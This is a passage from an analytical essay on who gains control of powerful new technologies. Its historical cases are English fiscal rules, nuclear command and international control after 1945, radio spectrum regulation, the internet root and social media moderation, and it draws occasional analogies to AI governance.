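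Cox estimates how much this strengthened Parliament's threat to cut off money. William and Mary's income averaged about £2.90 million a year, of which Cox counts £0.69 million as permanent. Parliament could end the other £2.21 million within a year. Discounted at 10 per cent, that is worth £2.01 million, or 69 per cent of their income, compared with 7 per cent for James II. By 1700, tax receipts had reached three times their average for 1665 to 1685. War with France would have required more taxes anyway, but Parliament was now willing to grant them.

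Cox also describes a limit that helps people coordinate. New laws forbade the Crown to keep a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. A king who meant to crush Parliament would have to break the law early in his preparations, giving his opponents more time to organise.

This evidence supports the idea that a rule can bind a powerful party that benefits from being bound, since a king whom lenders and taxpayers trust can raise more money. It is weaker evidence for preemption, because Parliament got its way only after decades of conflict, including a civil war, and because William needed its money. A ruler with an independent income would have had less reason to accept a six-month grant.

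The early United States comes closer to having rules designed before a struggle for control. In *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, Mittal and Weingast (2013) conclude that American constitutional democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800, except on slavery. One condition they identify is that a constitution must limit what a group can lose when its opponents take office, or the group may turn to force. Such stability is unusual. Law & Liberty's *The Stability of Constitutions* cites an estimate that the median country faces violent political change about once every eight years.

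Americans protected slavery by keeping a balance between free and slave states in the Senate, which let slaveholders block hostile laws. Weingast's *American Civil War Project* recounts that after the balance failed, slaveholders saw Lincoln's election in 1860 as a direct threat to their economy, and eleven of the fifteen slaveholding states seceded. The balance had held for decades by protecting a monstrous institution, so a rule's durability is not evidence that the rule is good.

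### Victors who bind themselves

Countries have no common parliament that can withhold money from them, but G. John Ikenberry, an American scholar of international relations, argues in *After Victory* (2001) that the winners of great wars sometimes limit their own power. The winner is at its strongest and expects its lead to shrink, so it gives up some immediate gains to build institutions that give weaker states a voice, in return for an order that may outlast its lead. Weaker states accept because the institutions reduce the danger that the winner will dominate or abandon them. Ikenberry considers the order that the United States built after 1945 the fullest example.

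The argument requires a winner that expects to need other countries later, since a state that thought its lead was permanent would have less reason to compromise. It does not require uncertainty about who will win, because everyone already knows who has won.

John Mearsheimer had already given the opposing view in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994–95). He argues that powerful states create institutions to preserve or increase their share of power, so institutions mirror the distribution of power and have little effect of their own. On this view, the balance of power between the United States and the Soviet Union kept the peace in Cold War Europe, and NATO merely reflected that balance.

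The two accounts make similar predictions while the balance of power is steady, so the useful evidence comes from periods when it changes or when a rule becomes burdensome. NATO survived the collapse of the Soviet Union and admitted several former Soviet allies. This fits Ikenberry's account better, though Mearsheimer could reply that the members still found American power useful. In 1971, on the other hand, the United States stopped converting foreign governments' dollars into gold. Its promise to do so was central to the monetary system it had helped design in 1944, and had become costly to keep. But it stayed in the International Monetary Fund, which came out of the same negotiations.

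Many specialists share some of Mearsheimer's doubts. Hadfield and Weingast report that scholars who disagree about much else in world politics expect countries to obey international law only when it serves domestic interests. Defenders of international law argue that countries that break it can face retaliation, damage to their reputation and exclusion from the benefits of cooperation. These penalties do not require a world government, and they resemble joint resistance in Weingast's game. They are least effective against a country whose trade or protection the others depend on.

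### One plague, two outcomes

Acemoglu and Robinson argue in *Why Nations Fail* (2012) that similar shocks to similar societies often end differently. This should not happen if the strongest party always prevails. They use the term "critical juncture" for a large shock that can turn small differences between institutions into large ones. Their leading example is the Black Death, which Nagar and Eaves retell in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (2026). In the 1300s the plague killed 30 to 50 per cent of Europe's population, and the shortage of workers pushed up wages. Lords in eastern Europe used their power to hold wages down, and serfdom grew stronger there. In western Europe workers gained bargaining power and serfdom weakened.

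An English statute of 1351 was meant to force wages back to their level before the plague, but employers competing for scarce workers often paid more. Generosity alone therefore does not explain why western lords lost control. Lords had been the strongest party in both regions, so their loss of control in the West refutes the claim that the strongest party always keeps it.

The Black Death is much weaker evidence for deliberate institutions. Nobody in western Europe had designed rules to protect workers after a plague. The differences that mattered, such as how well peasants and towns could organise, had developed over centuries for other reasons. A pessimist could also say that western peasants had become the stronger party because their labour was scarce. That reply supports the pessimist's theory only if an observer in 1350 could have made the same judgement, and the same scarcity in the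 east led to the opposite result. Nagar and Eaves expect AI to be another critical juncture, and they expect institutions to diverge more if its capabilities grow quickly and stay concentrated in a few countries.

### What designers cannot know

Even if early rules can hold, the people who write them may know too little to write good ones. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that an economy depends heavily on knowledge of particular times and places, which is scattered among so many people that no planner can collect it all. The political scientist James C. Scott made a related argument about government schemes in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). In one example, German foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single kind of tree, which were easier to count and cut. The first generation grew well, but the second did badly because the foresters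 had cleared away undergrowth and deadwood that kept the soil healthy.

A rapid transition makes this worse than Collingridge's dilemma alone would suggest, because the designers may not even know which technologies they need to govern. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a century of intellectual and technical progress arriving in the decade after 1925. They write that even someone trying hard to predict the resulting problems would not have come close to foreseeing many of them.

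The usual reply is that people can design procedures when they cannot design outcomes. Hayek would have accepted much of this. Hadfield and Weingast quote his definition of the rule of law as government "bound by rules fixed and announced beforehand". He objected to directing an economy towards particular results, which requires far more knowledge than setting general limits on those who govern it. A procedure can specify which body will make a decision and when it must act, without settling what it will decide. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on what would mark the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI having automated half the labour of machine learning researchers. Somebody would still have to measure that, and AI companies would hold most of the data.

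Procedures can be badly designed too. The Articles of Confederation, the first American constitution, left the national government without a reliable income of its own. Mittal, Rakove and Weingast find that the Articles made federal measures almost impossible to enforce and hindered the government from adapting to unforeseen events. The amendment procedure was also badly designed, because any change required the consent of every state.

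Flexibility also makes rules harder to enforce in Weingast's game. Citizens can act together against a breach only if they recognise it as one, and they would struggle to agree on whether a committee had breached a vague instruction to act reasonably. Parliament's short tax grants avoided this problem. Parliament did not have to forecast what William would do with the money, and when a grant ran out, anyone could see whether he was still collecting the tax.

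## Nuclear weapons after 1945

In August 1945 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It had no settled rule about who could order their use, and no agreement with other countries about who else might build them. Officials tried to resolve both questions within a year, and many of their records are now public.

### Who may order a nuclear strike

Britain started the first concerted bomb programme and later merged it into the American one. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, before the bomb existed, the two governments promised not to use it against third parties without each other's consent.

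Within the American government, the Army made most of the decisions. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, wrote the order of 25 July 1945 to bomb Japan, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson approved it. President Harry Truman gave no written approval, according to *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, an entry on The President and the Bomb, a reference site about American nuclear command. Groves later described Truman's part as "noninterference". The order also authorized the use of further bombs as soon as they were ready, so the Army did not need a new decision to bomb a third city.

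On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported that the next bomb would be ready in about a week. General George Marshall, the Army's Chief of Staff, wrote back that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". That same day, Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of killing another 100,000 people too horrible. Japan had also sent an offer of surrender that morning, which probably influenced him too, Knight-Boyle writes in *All the King's Weapons*, a 2025 report for the Federation of American Scientists.

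In the week of Hiroshima, the Army had ad hoc power over the use of atomic weapons because it held the bombs, the aircraft, the crews and a standing order. Truman took that power away four days after the bombing, and the generals obeyed because American officers already accepted that the president commands them. His control therefore depended largely on a constitution written in 1787, which was not designed for nuclear weapons.

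Congress took up control of nuclear weapons that autumn. The *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), describes a first bill that would have let serving officers sit on the governing board and hold its top administrative posts. Congress rejected it and passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission, five civilians appointed by the president, made the weapons and kept custody of them. The Act did not specify who could order their use, but it let the president order the commission to hand weapons over to the military for whatever purpose he thought national defence required.

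Custody gave civilians control over the use of nuclear weapons, because the military could not drop a bomb it did not have. Physical possession mattered because early bombs had no locks, so anyone who had one could detonate it.

The armed forces spent the next few years trying to get the bombs back. In November 1947 General Brereton, who chaired the committee that linked the military to the commission, argued that the forces could not be ready for war without custody. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought the bombs too complicated for soldiers to maintain. General Kenneth Nichols replied that a weapon would be reliable only if the people who would use it in battle also assembled and repaired it. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Truman decided to leave custody with the civilians. He told his defence secretary that he did not want "some dashing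 lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop a bomb.

Truman's refusal left open the formal question of who could authorise a nuclear attack. The Secretary of the Army, Kenneth Royall, had raised it in May 1948. He thought the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, might do so on their own initiative, or the government might reserve the decision to the president or some other official. The State Department noted that the question had never officially come before it. *NSC-30, “United States Policy on Atomic Warfare”*, from The President and the Bomb, recounts that Edmund Gullion, a member of the department's staff, thought the authority must lie with the president, the National Security Council and the Joint Chiefs. Gullion did not explain how they would share it.

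One sentence of the National Security Council's *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare* (NSC-30), from September 1948, gives the decision to use nuclear weapons to the Chief Executive, "when he considers such decision to be required". Most of the rest of the paper argues against deciding anything else in advance, including whether the United States would use the bomb at all, because nobody could foresee the next war and "a prescription preceding diagnosis could invite disaster".

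NSC-30 thus established a procedure without deciding the outcome, but the procedure did not require the president to consult anyone, meet any test or explain the decision afterwards. The Council formalised, without changing it, a power Truman had taken three years earlier.

Officials soon described this policy as law. On 30 November 1950, after Truman caused alarm by discussing the bomb's possible use in Korea, the White House announced that "by law" only the president could authorise it. No such law existed. The President and the Bomb suggests that the statement stretched the custody provisions of the 1946 Act. A State Department paper made the same mistake five months later. The error may have strengthened the rule, since people are more likely to expect each other to follow a rule they believe is law. The argument that the Constitution gives the president this power as commander in chief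 became common only later.

Britain lost its right to refuse consent during this period. By early 1946 negotiators had reduced it to a right to prior consultation, and in 1948 the two governments agreed that the Quebec Agreement was no longer in effect. When Prime Minister Clement Attlee went to Washington in December 1950 to ask for a commitment, Truman offered only his "desire" to keep Attlee informed. The pessimist's best evidence in this case is that two governments agreed on a rule before either had the weapon, and the stronger one got out of it once it no longer needed the weaker one's scientists.

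### From nine weapons to sixteen thousand

Civilian custody lasted only slightly longer than the British veto. According to *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, a White House paper from the 1960s, some non-nuclear parts went to bases in Britain in August 1950, and Truman authorised a transfer to the military on 6 April 1951. The armed forces never held more than nine complete weapons under Truman, and those were on Guam.

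President Dwight Eisenhower, who took office in 1953, gradually gave up the separation. The Defense Department had full custody of the weapons at military storage sites by 1959. When Eisenhower left office in January 1961, the stockpile contained more than 18,000 weapons, and the military held about 90 per cent of them.

Technology was part of the reason. With early bombs, the commission could keep the nuclear core while the Air Force kept the rest, but newer "sealed-pit" weapons came with the core already inside. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, also planned to go to war much faster. In the late 1940s it expected to need 40 to 45 days, but by 1957 it expected to need two hours. Waiting for civilians to hand over the bombs would have used up much of that time.

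The commission had preempted military control of the stockpile for a little over four years. Presidents then bypassed the commission, using a power of transfer that Congress had written into the original Act, so the military did not need to capture it. The commission's strength depended on physical possession of the weapons, and an institution like that is weak if someone else can order it to hand them over.

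Once the armed forces held the weapons, presidential control depended on orders, discipline and eventually locks on the weapons. Eisenhower also delegated some of his authority in advance. In 1956 he allowed air defence units to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. Instructions he approved in 1959 let certain commanders respond to a major attack if they could not reach him in time. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the new national security adviser, warned President John F. Kennedy that a subordinate commander facing a substantial Russian military action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative.

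Kennedy left the instructions in place. Knight-Boyle reports that standing orders between 1957 and 1968 also called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. President Lyndon Johnson revised the orders in October 1968, as all the advisers at the meeting recommended. The last known advance authority ended in 1992. The Defense Department did not finish fitting submarines with a device that prevents crews from launching missiles on their own until 1997. For decades, then, some officers held part of the de facto power over nuclear weapons, although the president held the de jure power.

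### A restraint that became permanent

Truman took control of the bomb to keep the military from using it. Today the usual argument for presidential control is that one person can order retaliation before incoming missiles land. The rule outlasted its original purpose, and Kennedy admitted in 1962 that logic did not explain it, saying of the president that "history had given him this power."

The United States now has nearly four thousand nuclear weapons in its stockpile, and the president can order their use without anyone else's agreement. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but crews in missile bunkers would know little about why an order had come, and they are trained to presume that it is lawful. Senior officials have sometimes improvised checks on this power. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried about President Richard Nixon's behaviour, told officers to come to him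 or the secretary of state if Nixon ordered a launch. General Mark Milley made a similar request near the end of Donald Trump's first term. Neither man had the authority to stop a launch, so these checks were also ad hoc uses of power.

Some members of Congress want a formal limit on nuclear first strikes. In January 2025 Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced a bill that would require Congress to approve any first strike. The bill was also reintroduced in 2019 but did not become law. In May 2025 Representative Scott Peters proposed a bill that would require the defence secretary to certify to Congress that a first-strike order is valid and legal. Both bills will lapse if the current Congress does not pass them before it ends in January 2027.

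Knight-Boyle doubts that any such law would work well. Officials might disagree in a crisis about whether an attack was imminent. Limiting the president's command in wartime could be unconstitutional. Giving the defence secretary a veto would empower an unelected official who was chosen by the president and might be dead or unreachable. She concludes that sole authority may be the best arrangement available while nuclear weapons exist, and that the only complete remedy is to eliminate them.

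These objections are strongest when missiles are already on their way. They are weaker for a first strike in peacetime, when a president would normally have hours or days to consult. The law professor Matthew Waxman and the political scientist Richard Betts, for example, would require the defence secretary and the attorney general to certify an order, except under enemy attack. In a recent poll, 61 per cent of Americans were uncomfortable with sole authority. Knight-Boyle also mentions that presidents are unlikely to limit their own power, which probably helps explain why sole authority persists anyway.

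### Three plans for international control

Efforts to control the bomb internationally began with unusually good foresight. In 1944, before anyone had tested a bomb, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Churchill and Roosevelt about a nuclear arms race. That September two American science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. Collingridge's complaint that people learn about a technology's harms too late therefore hardly applies here.

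*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes what happened next. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson to prepare an American position. A group led by David Lilienthal, who later chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave the committee technical advice. Its members included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The group's report became the basis for the plan that the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet plan five days later.

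| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of dangerous work | An international authority owns the uranium and runs all work with military uses | The authority runs dangerous work, but private firms may mine and refine | States ban the weapon and exchange scientific information |
| Early steps | States disclose information in stages | The Soviet Union submits to a survey of its resources | States destroy their bombs within three months |
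| American bombs | The United States hands them over at the end | The United States starts to destroy them only after controls are in place | The United States destroys them at the start |
| Response to a breach | Other states have plants of their own to fall back on | Swift punishment, with no veto | Each state punishes offenders under its own law, and the Security Council veto remains |

Under the first plan, the authority would spread its reactors and factories among several countries, so that if the system collapsed and each government seized the plants on its territory, no country would have a large advantage. This safeguard came close to a self-enforcing rule, because it reduced what a state could gain by breaking the agreement.

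The plan also relied on two mistaken technical assumptions. Its designers thought they could "denature" nuclear fuel to make it useless for bombs, which is impossible. They also thought uranium was rare enough for one authority to control. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a history published by Los Alamos, notes that uranium had proved too abundant for that by the 1950s. Even if every government had signed, the authority would have needed to redesign its controls within a decade.

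Negotiations stalled over who should go first, because each plan created a commitment problem for one side. Under Baruch's plan, the United States could have learned where the Soviet mines and laboratories were, then abandoned the agreement and kept its bombs. Henry Wallace compared this to asking the Soviet Union to show its only two cards before the Americans decided whether to keep playing. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some.

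Baruch concentrated on abolishing the veto, so that a great power could not block its own punishment. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought this was pointless. If a great power broke the treaty, the only serious penalty would be war, and the others could go to war without a vote.

The United Nations commission supported the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet agreement, the vote had no practical effect. Talks continued for almost three more years, according to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress. The commission admitted a stalemate in May 1948, and the talks ended in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet nuclear test.

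### Why the talks failed

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that there were more than enough causes to produce the failure. The most basic was a conflict between openness and safety. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have revealed targets for its bombers, and Stalin did not want foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union at all.

Neither government wanted an agreement enough to accept such a risk. American planners valued the bomb as a counterweight to the larger Soviet army. Many expected their monopoly to last for years, and one war plan assumed it would probably last until 1956. Stalin had been fully committed to building a Soviet bomb since August 1945. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Meanwhile, disputes over Poland, Germany and Iran were destroying what trust remained from the war.

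Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better-informed policymaking would have changed the result. They think a different result would have required something as drastic as Stalin's death in 1945, or two countries with equal forces and fewer conflicting interests. Their argument is persuasive about the plans that governments proposed. It is less certain that every possible plan would have failed, since the United States never offered to give up anything important early on. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones.

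The veil of uncertainty did little to encourage agreement, because most American officials thought they already knew who was ahead. They were right, but they misjudged how long the American nuclear monopoly would last. An overconfident party may still sign an agreement that protects the loser, but Baruch's plan offered the Soviet Union little protection while the United States kept its bombs.

While the United States had a nuclear monopoly, several generals and well-known writers called for a preventive attack on the Soviet Union, much as models of the commitment problem would predict. The government did not launch one because the public was tired of war, officials overestimated their lead, and the Soviet army would probably have overrun much of Europe in response. So even a large shift in power does not lead to war if the declining side does not foresee it or expects the fighting to do it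 too much harm.

The deadlock in international talks on controlling atomic energy also affected American policy on using the bomb. The National Security Council reasoned in NSC-30 that the United States should limit its own use only to the extent that international control succeeded, so it recommended no limits.

International control failed completely as an attempt at preemption. The American monopoly ended soon afterwards, when the Soviet Union built its own bomb, and the two countries then restrained each other mainly by threatening retaliation. None of the four outcomes describes how the monopoly ended, because no institution displaced or formalised it.

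### The agency and the treaty

In 1953 Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology with countries that promised not to use it for weapons, and in 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency inspects nuclear materials and facilities. Unlike the authority Acheson and Lilienthal had wanted, it does not own the world's uranium or run its dangerous plants.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave the IAEA a larger role. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. The treaty recognises only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China as nuclear powers, because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Those five promise to negotiate towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline.

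The Non-Proliferation Treaty formalised the power that the five recognised nuclear states already held. It was preemptive for most other members, which accepted inspections before they had built a weapon. These included rich industrial countries that could have built one, such as West Germany and Japan. This was a success for a deliberate institution, although many of these countries also had less need for a bomb because a nuclear-armed ally protected them. Unlike the treaties on Antarctica and outer space, the treaty never bound the strongest states as tightly as the weaker ones.

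The system has also had failures. India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without ever joining the treaty, and North Korea joined but later announced its withdrawal and tested a bomb. Summerscales points out that peaceful nuclear assistance helped some countries, including India and Pakistan, start weapons programmes. The American and Soviet arms race continued until the world had produced well over 50,000 weapons.

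Technology eventually eased the conflict between openness and safety that had helped defeat Baruch's plan. Satellites, earthquake sensors and air sampling let countries monitor each other's nuclear activities from a distance and rely less on inspectors on the ground. Better instruments can make an agreement possible years after the first attempt fails, although by then the strongest parties may already have what the agreement was meant to stop them from acquiring.

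### A single case, and how AI differs

The American rule and the international talks do not provide independent evidence, because the same war, president and rivalry shaped both. Sole authority owed a great deal to Truman's horror at what the bomb had done. A president who saw the bomb as an ordinary weapon might have left it with the Army. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that one large shock could have changed the outcome of the talks too, and they put more weight on how people reasoned and bargained than on the final result.

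Zaidi and Dafoe also list ways in which AI differs from nuclear technology. Governments funded and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas private companies develop most AI. Marshall's handwritten order worked because Groves was a soldier, and a president cannot direct a company's engineers in the same way without some legal authority. Nuclear tests and missile sites are also easier to detect than comparable AI developments. Once a country can reliably retaliate against a nuclear attack, more bombs add little to its security. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which further advances in AI would stop being worth having, which would make it harder for rivals to agree on a limit.

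Other differences could make agreement on AI easier. In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe thought that today's great powers knew more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946, and that their interests were less directly opposed. But everyone who debated the Baruch Plan had seen what happened to Hiroshima, and people may have to write the rules for AI before they have seen a comparable disaster.

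## Radio, internet addresses and social media

Governments controlled the atomic bomb from the beginning, but private owners have run most radio stations, websites and social networks. With all three, people were using a shared resource before anyone had settled who could deny them access. Officials then had to decide how much of the existing private control to accept.

### Radio before 1927

Two stations that broadcast on the same frequency in the same area drown each other out, so somebody has to decide who uses which frequency. The American Radio Act of 1912 required operators to get a licence from the Secretary of Commerce. Congress wrote it for radio telegraphy, in which one operator sends messages to another, and it gave nobody an exclusive frequency. Regular broadcasting to the public began in November 1920. By the end of 1922 there were 576 stations (Hazlett, 1990, *The Rationality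 of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*), and the Department of Commerce had at first put them all on one frequency.

In 1923 a federal court ruled that Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover could choose a station's frequency and hours but could not refuse it a licence. Hoover expanded the band to about seventy channels that year. When those were full, he stopped issuing licences, as the established broadcasters had asked him to. A newcomer then had to buy an existing station to get its frequency. The *Chicago Tribune* bought one for $50,000 in 1924. Two years later RCA paid $1 million for a New York station, and $800,000 of that was for the frequency. Hoover's rationing was ad hoc power exercised by a public official, since the court had already ruled that he could not refuse licences.

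The system collapsed in 1926. Zenith, a Chicago broadcaster, had moved to a frequency Hoover had not assigned it, and in April a federal court ruled that he had no power over frequencies or hours either. Instead of appealing, Hoover sought an opinion from the acting attorney general, who also found against him on 8 July. By December about seventy-five new stations had gone on the air, about as many existing ones had changed frequency, and listeners were complaining of squeals and jumbled words.

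Hazlett argues that Hoover let this happen. Hoover had wanted a new law for years, and later recalled congressmen telling him that his voluntary system worked too well to need one. After the ruling, nearly all the broadcasters urged him to arrange a truce among them. He refused, and he did not call the industry conference he had held every year since 1922. This evidence is circumstantial, but Hoover had said he would welcome a test case, and others at the time interpreted his inaction the same way. If they were right, the pacing problem explains only part of this governance gap, because the law was out of date but Hoover also chose not to make up for its defects, expecting disorder to help him get a better one.

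### The Oak Leaves case and the Radio Act

While Congress debated, a state court in Illinois temporarily protected a station's frequency from a newcomer. The *Tribune*'s station, WGN, had built an audience at 990 kilohertz. In September 1926 another Chicago station moved to a nearby frequency and argued that a gap of 40 kilohertz was enough to prevent most interference. In *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station*, Judge Francis Wilson compared a frequency to a trade name, which a business can own by making it known to the public. He held that "priority of time creates a superiority in right" and ordered the newcomer to stay at least 50 kilohertz away until a final hearing.

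Within weeks, both houses of Congress passed a resolution requiring broadcasters to sign a waiver of any claim to own a frequency. The Radio Act of 23 February 1927 then created a five-member Federal Radio Commission, which could grant temporary licences when doing so would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity".

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1959 that Congress erred because it did not realise that property rights and a market could prevent interference. Hazlett replies that lawmakers understood this well but rejected that approach because regulation suited them better. In his account, the Act was a deal in which established stations kept their frequencies free of charge and gained protection from new competitors. Politicians gained influence over who held a licence, and a rule that stations giving airtime to one candidate must treat rival candidates equally.

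The commission's early decisions fit this account. It sent stations back to their old assignments, declined to renew 83 licences in July 1927, and let some large stations broadcast at ten times the previous maximum power. It also refused to widen the broadcast band, which took up one of the 23 megahertz that radio was using. Universities had supported the bill that created the commission, but the number of educational stations fell from 98 in 1927 to 43 in 1933.

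In *Radio Regulation Revisited*, Moss and Fein (2003) argue against Hazlett. They accept that lawmakers knew about the property-rights option, but think fear of concentrated political power led them to reject it. Representative Luther Johnson of Texas warned in 1926 that chains of stations would soon reach more than half of all citizens at once. If a trust bought every newspaper, he said, rivals could start new ones, but nobody could start a new station once the frequencies ran out. Senator James Couzens worried that one company could buy all the stations in Chicago, which tradable rights would have made easier. Moss and Fein also note that the Act barred foreigners from holding licences. The ban reduced the number of potential buyers for a station, so it is hard to explain as a favour to station owners.

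Moss and Fein are persuasive about the motives of Congress, though they concede that lawmakers could have used such arguments to hide other motives. Their account explains the commission's behaviour less well. Officials who feared that too few people would control radio had good reason to open more channels. The commission said that a wider band would inconvenience listeners, and the industry argued that they would have to buy new sets. But as Hazlett notes, people could have kept their old sets and lost nothing. Both accounts can be largely right, because Congress wrote the "public interest" standard and the commission applied it. Congress left the term undefined. Hoover strongly influenced the choice of commissioners, and they decided that the standard favoured stations with good equipment, plenty of money and a long record of service.

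Hazlett (2014) finds further evidence in the Communications Act of 1934, which re-enacted the whole 1927 law after Congress had seen seven years of results. The re-enactment suggests that most members found those results tolerable. It is weaker evidence that they had intended them, since re-enacting a law is easier than rewriting it over the objections of the industry that has grown up under it.

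The court's solution may also have had limited reach, because *Oak Leaves* was a temporary order from one trial court and radio signals cross state lines. Hazlett grants that it could not settle the question for the whole country, although other stations soon brought similar suits. The court's rule would have favoured established stations too, because it gave each frequency to whoever had used it first. But it would have let newcomers settle on an unused frequency without asking anyone, while the Act required them to get the commission's permission. Congress did preempt private ownership of the airwaves, but the commission then formalised most of the private control that already existed.

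### Jon Postel and the root of the internet

The internet needs a single agreed list of address endings, such as .com and .uk, so that computers can find the machines that keep the records for each ending. This master list is called the root. In the 1990s, thirteen root servers around the world answered queries about it, and twelve of them copied it from the thirteenth.

Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, had kept the internet's registers of names and numbers since the 1970s, when its users were a small group of researchers. The US Defense Department paid for the work, but no statute gave him authority. Engineers followed his decisions because they trusted him and because everyone needed the same list. He was careful to avoid decisions that would have strained that trust, so he assigned country endings from a list kept by an international standards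 body and never had to judge whether a disputed territory was a country.

This arrangement came under strain when domain names became valuable. A private company, Network Solutions, had registered .com names since 1993 under an agreement with the National Science Foundation, and in 1995 it began charging $50 a year for each name. It also ran the main root server. Postel and his allies planned to create new domain endings and break the company's monopoly, while the Clinton administration was preparing its own plan.

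On 28 January 1998 Postel emailed the operators of eight of the twelve other root servers and asked them to copy the list from his machine instead of the company's. All eight did. The remaining servers, which the company and US government agencies ran, stayed as they were. Users noticed nothing because the two lists were identical, but Postel could now add or remove an ending on most of the root servers. Ira Magaziner, the White House adviser in charge of internet policy, demanded that he reverse the change. Postel called it a test and undid it within about a week.

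Neither Postel nor the government could cite a law establishing who controlled the root, so both relied on de facto power. Postel took control of most of the system with one email because the operators trusted him. The government had money, contracts and the threat of legal trouble, and it got control back with a telephone call. It is unclear whether anyone could have told beforehand which side was stronger.

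The Commerce Department published its proposal two days after Postel's email. Its final policy in June called for a private non-profit body to take over, and the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) was founded in California that September. Postel, who had helped design it, died in October. The government intended to withdraw by 2000 but kept a contract that required its approval for every change to the root. The contract formalised the control Magaziner had asserted in January.

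American officials rarely used this control openly. In 2005, however, the Commerce Department asked ICANN to delay .xxx, a new domain ending for pornography, after religious groups had objected. Other governments also had doubts. ICANN's board rejected the application. The American request helped delay .xxx for years, but it went ahead in 2011, after an independent panel found in 2010 that the board had broken its own rules.

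In March 2014 the US Commerce Department announced that it would give up its role in overseeing internet addresses if internet companies, engineers, governments and user groups could agree on a replacement. It ruled out any plan that would put governments in charge. Its contract with ICANN expired on 1 October 2016, after a federal judge refused a request from four American states to block the handover. Representatives of ICANN's groups can now act together to reject its budget or remove its directors.

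The United States, the strongest party, thus gave up formal control it could have kept, eighteen years after promising to do so. This fits Ikenberry's account of powerful states that bind themselves to preserve an order they like. Several governments wanted to move control of the internet's names to a United Nations agency, and leaving the root with ICANN was a way to prevent that. The United States also gave up little, since ICANN remained in California and subject to American courts.

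Something close to a self-enforcing rule now protects the root. The organisations that run the root servers could refuse to copy a list that somebody had abused, though they would risk splitting the internet. In March 2022, a few days after Russia invaded Ukraine, ICANN refused a Ukrainian request to remove Russia's .ru domain from the root, saying it had to remain neutral. Ukraine had much sympathy but little leverage over ICANN, so the refusal is limited evidence of how ICANN would respond to the same request from Washington.

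### Social media companies as rule-makers

Congress deliberately created much of the private power over social media. In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it moderated its message boards. Four years earlier, a service that did not screen its users' posts had won a similar case, so the safest course was to moderate nothing. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 removed this penalty for moderating. It bars courts from treating online services as the publishers of their users' posts, and it protects services that remove material in good faith. Companies could therefore make almost any rules they liked, or choose to have none.

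The legal scholar Kate Klonick described how platforms used this freedom in *The New Governors* (2018), drawing partly on interviews with people who had worked at Facebook, YouTube and Twitter. Facebook's moderators began with about a page of things to delete and a general instruction to take down whatever made them feel bad. As the number of users grew and moderators in other countries took over the work, relying on instinct no longer gave consistent results, so the company wrote long internal rulebooks. American lawyers strongly committed to free speech wrote many of the early policies.

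Klonick argues that the companies had become private governors of speech, with rules and people to enforce them, but without voters who could remove them. They still needed to keep users and advertisers, and they changed their rules when journalists or governments embarrassed them. But leaving is a weak threat when all of a user's friends are on the same service, an example of the lock-in that Arthur described.

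In 2020 Facebook (now Meta) set up an Oversight Board to review some of its decisions. The board's members are outside experts, and a Meta-funded trust pays for its work. According to the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, Meta must carry out the board's rulings on particular posts. Meta treats the board's broader recommendations as advice.

The Oversight Board has used its binding power on matters important to Facebook. In May 2021 it upheld the company's suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol, but found that the suspension could not be left open-ended. Facebook then set a term of two years. The board's advice has also had some influence. In its annual report for 2024, the board counts more than 300 recommendations since January 2021 and reports implementation or progress on 74 per cent of them. That category is generous, because progress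 can fall well short of the change the board wanted.

### January 2025 and after

On 7 January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would replace professional fact-checking in the United States with "community notes" written by users on misleading posts. It would also relax its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. Many observers saw this as an attempt to please the incoming Trump administration, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*.

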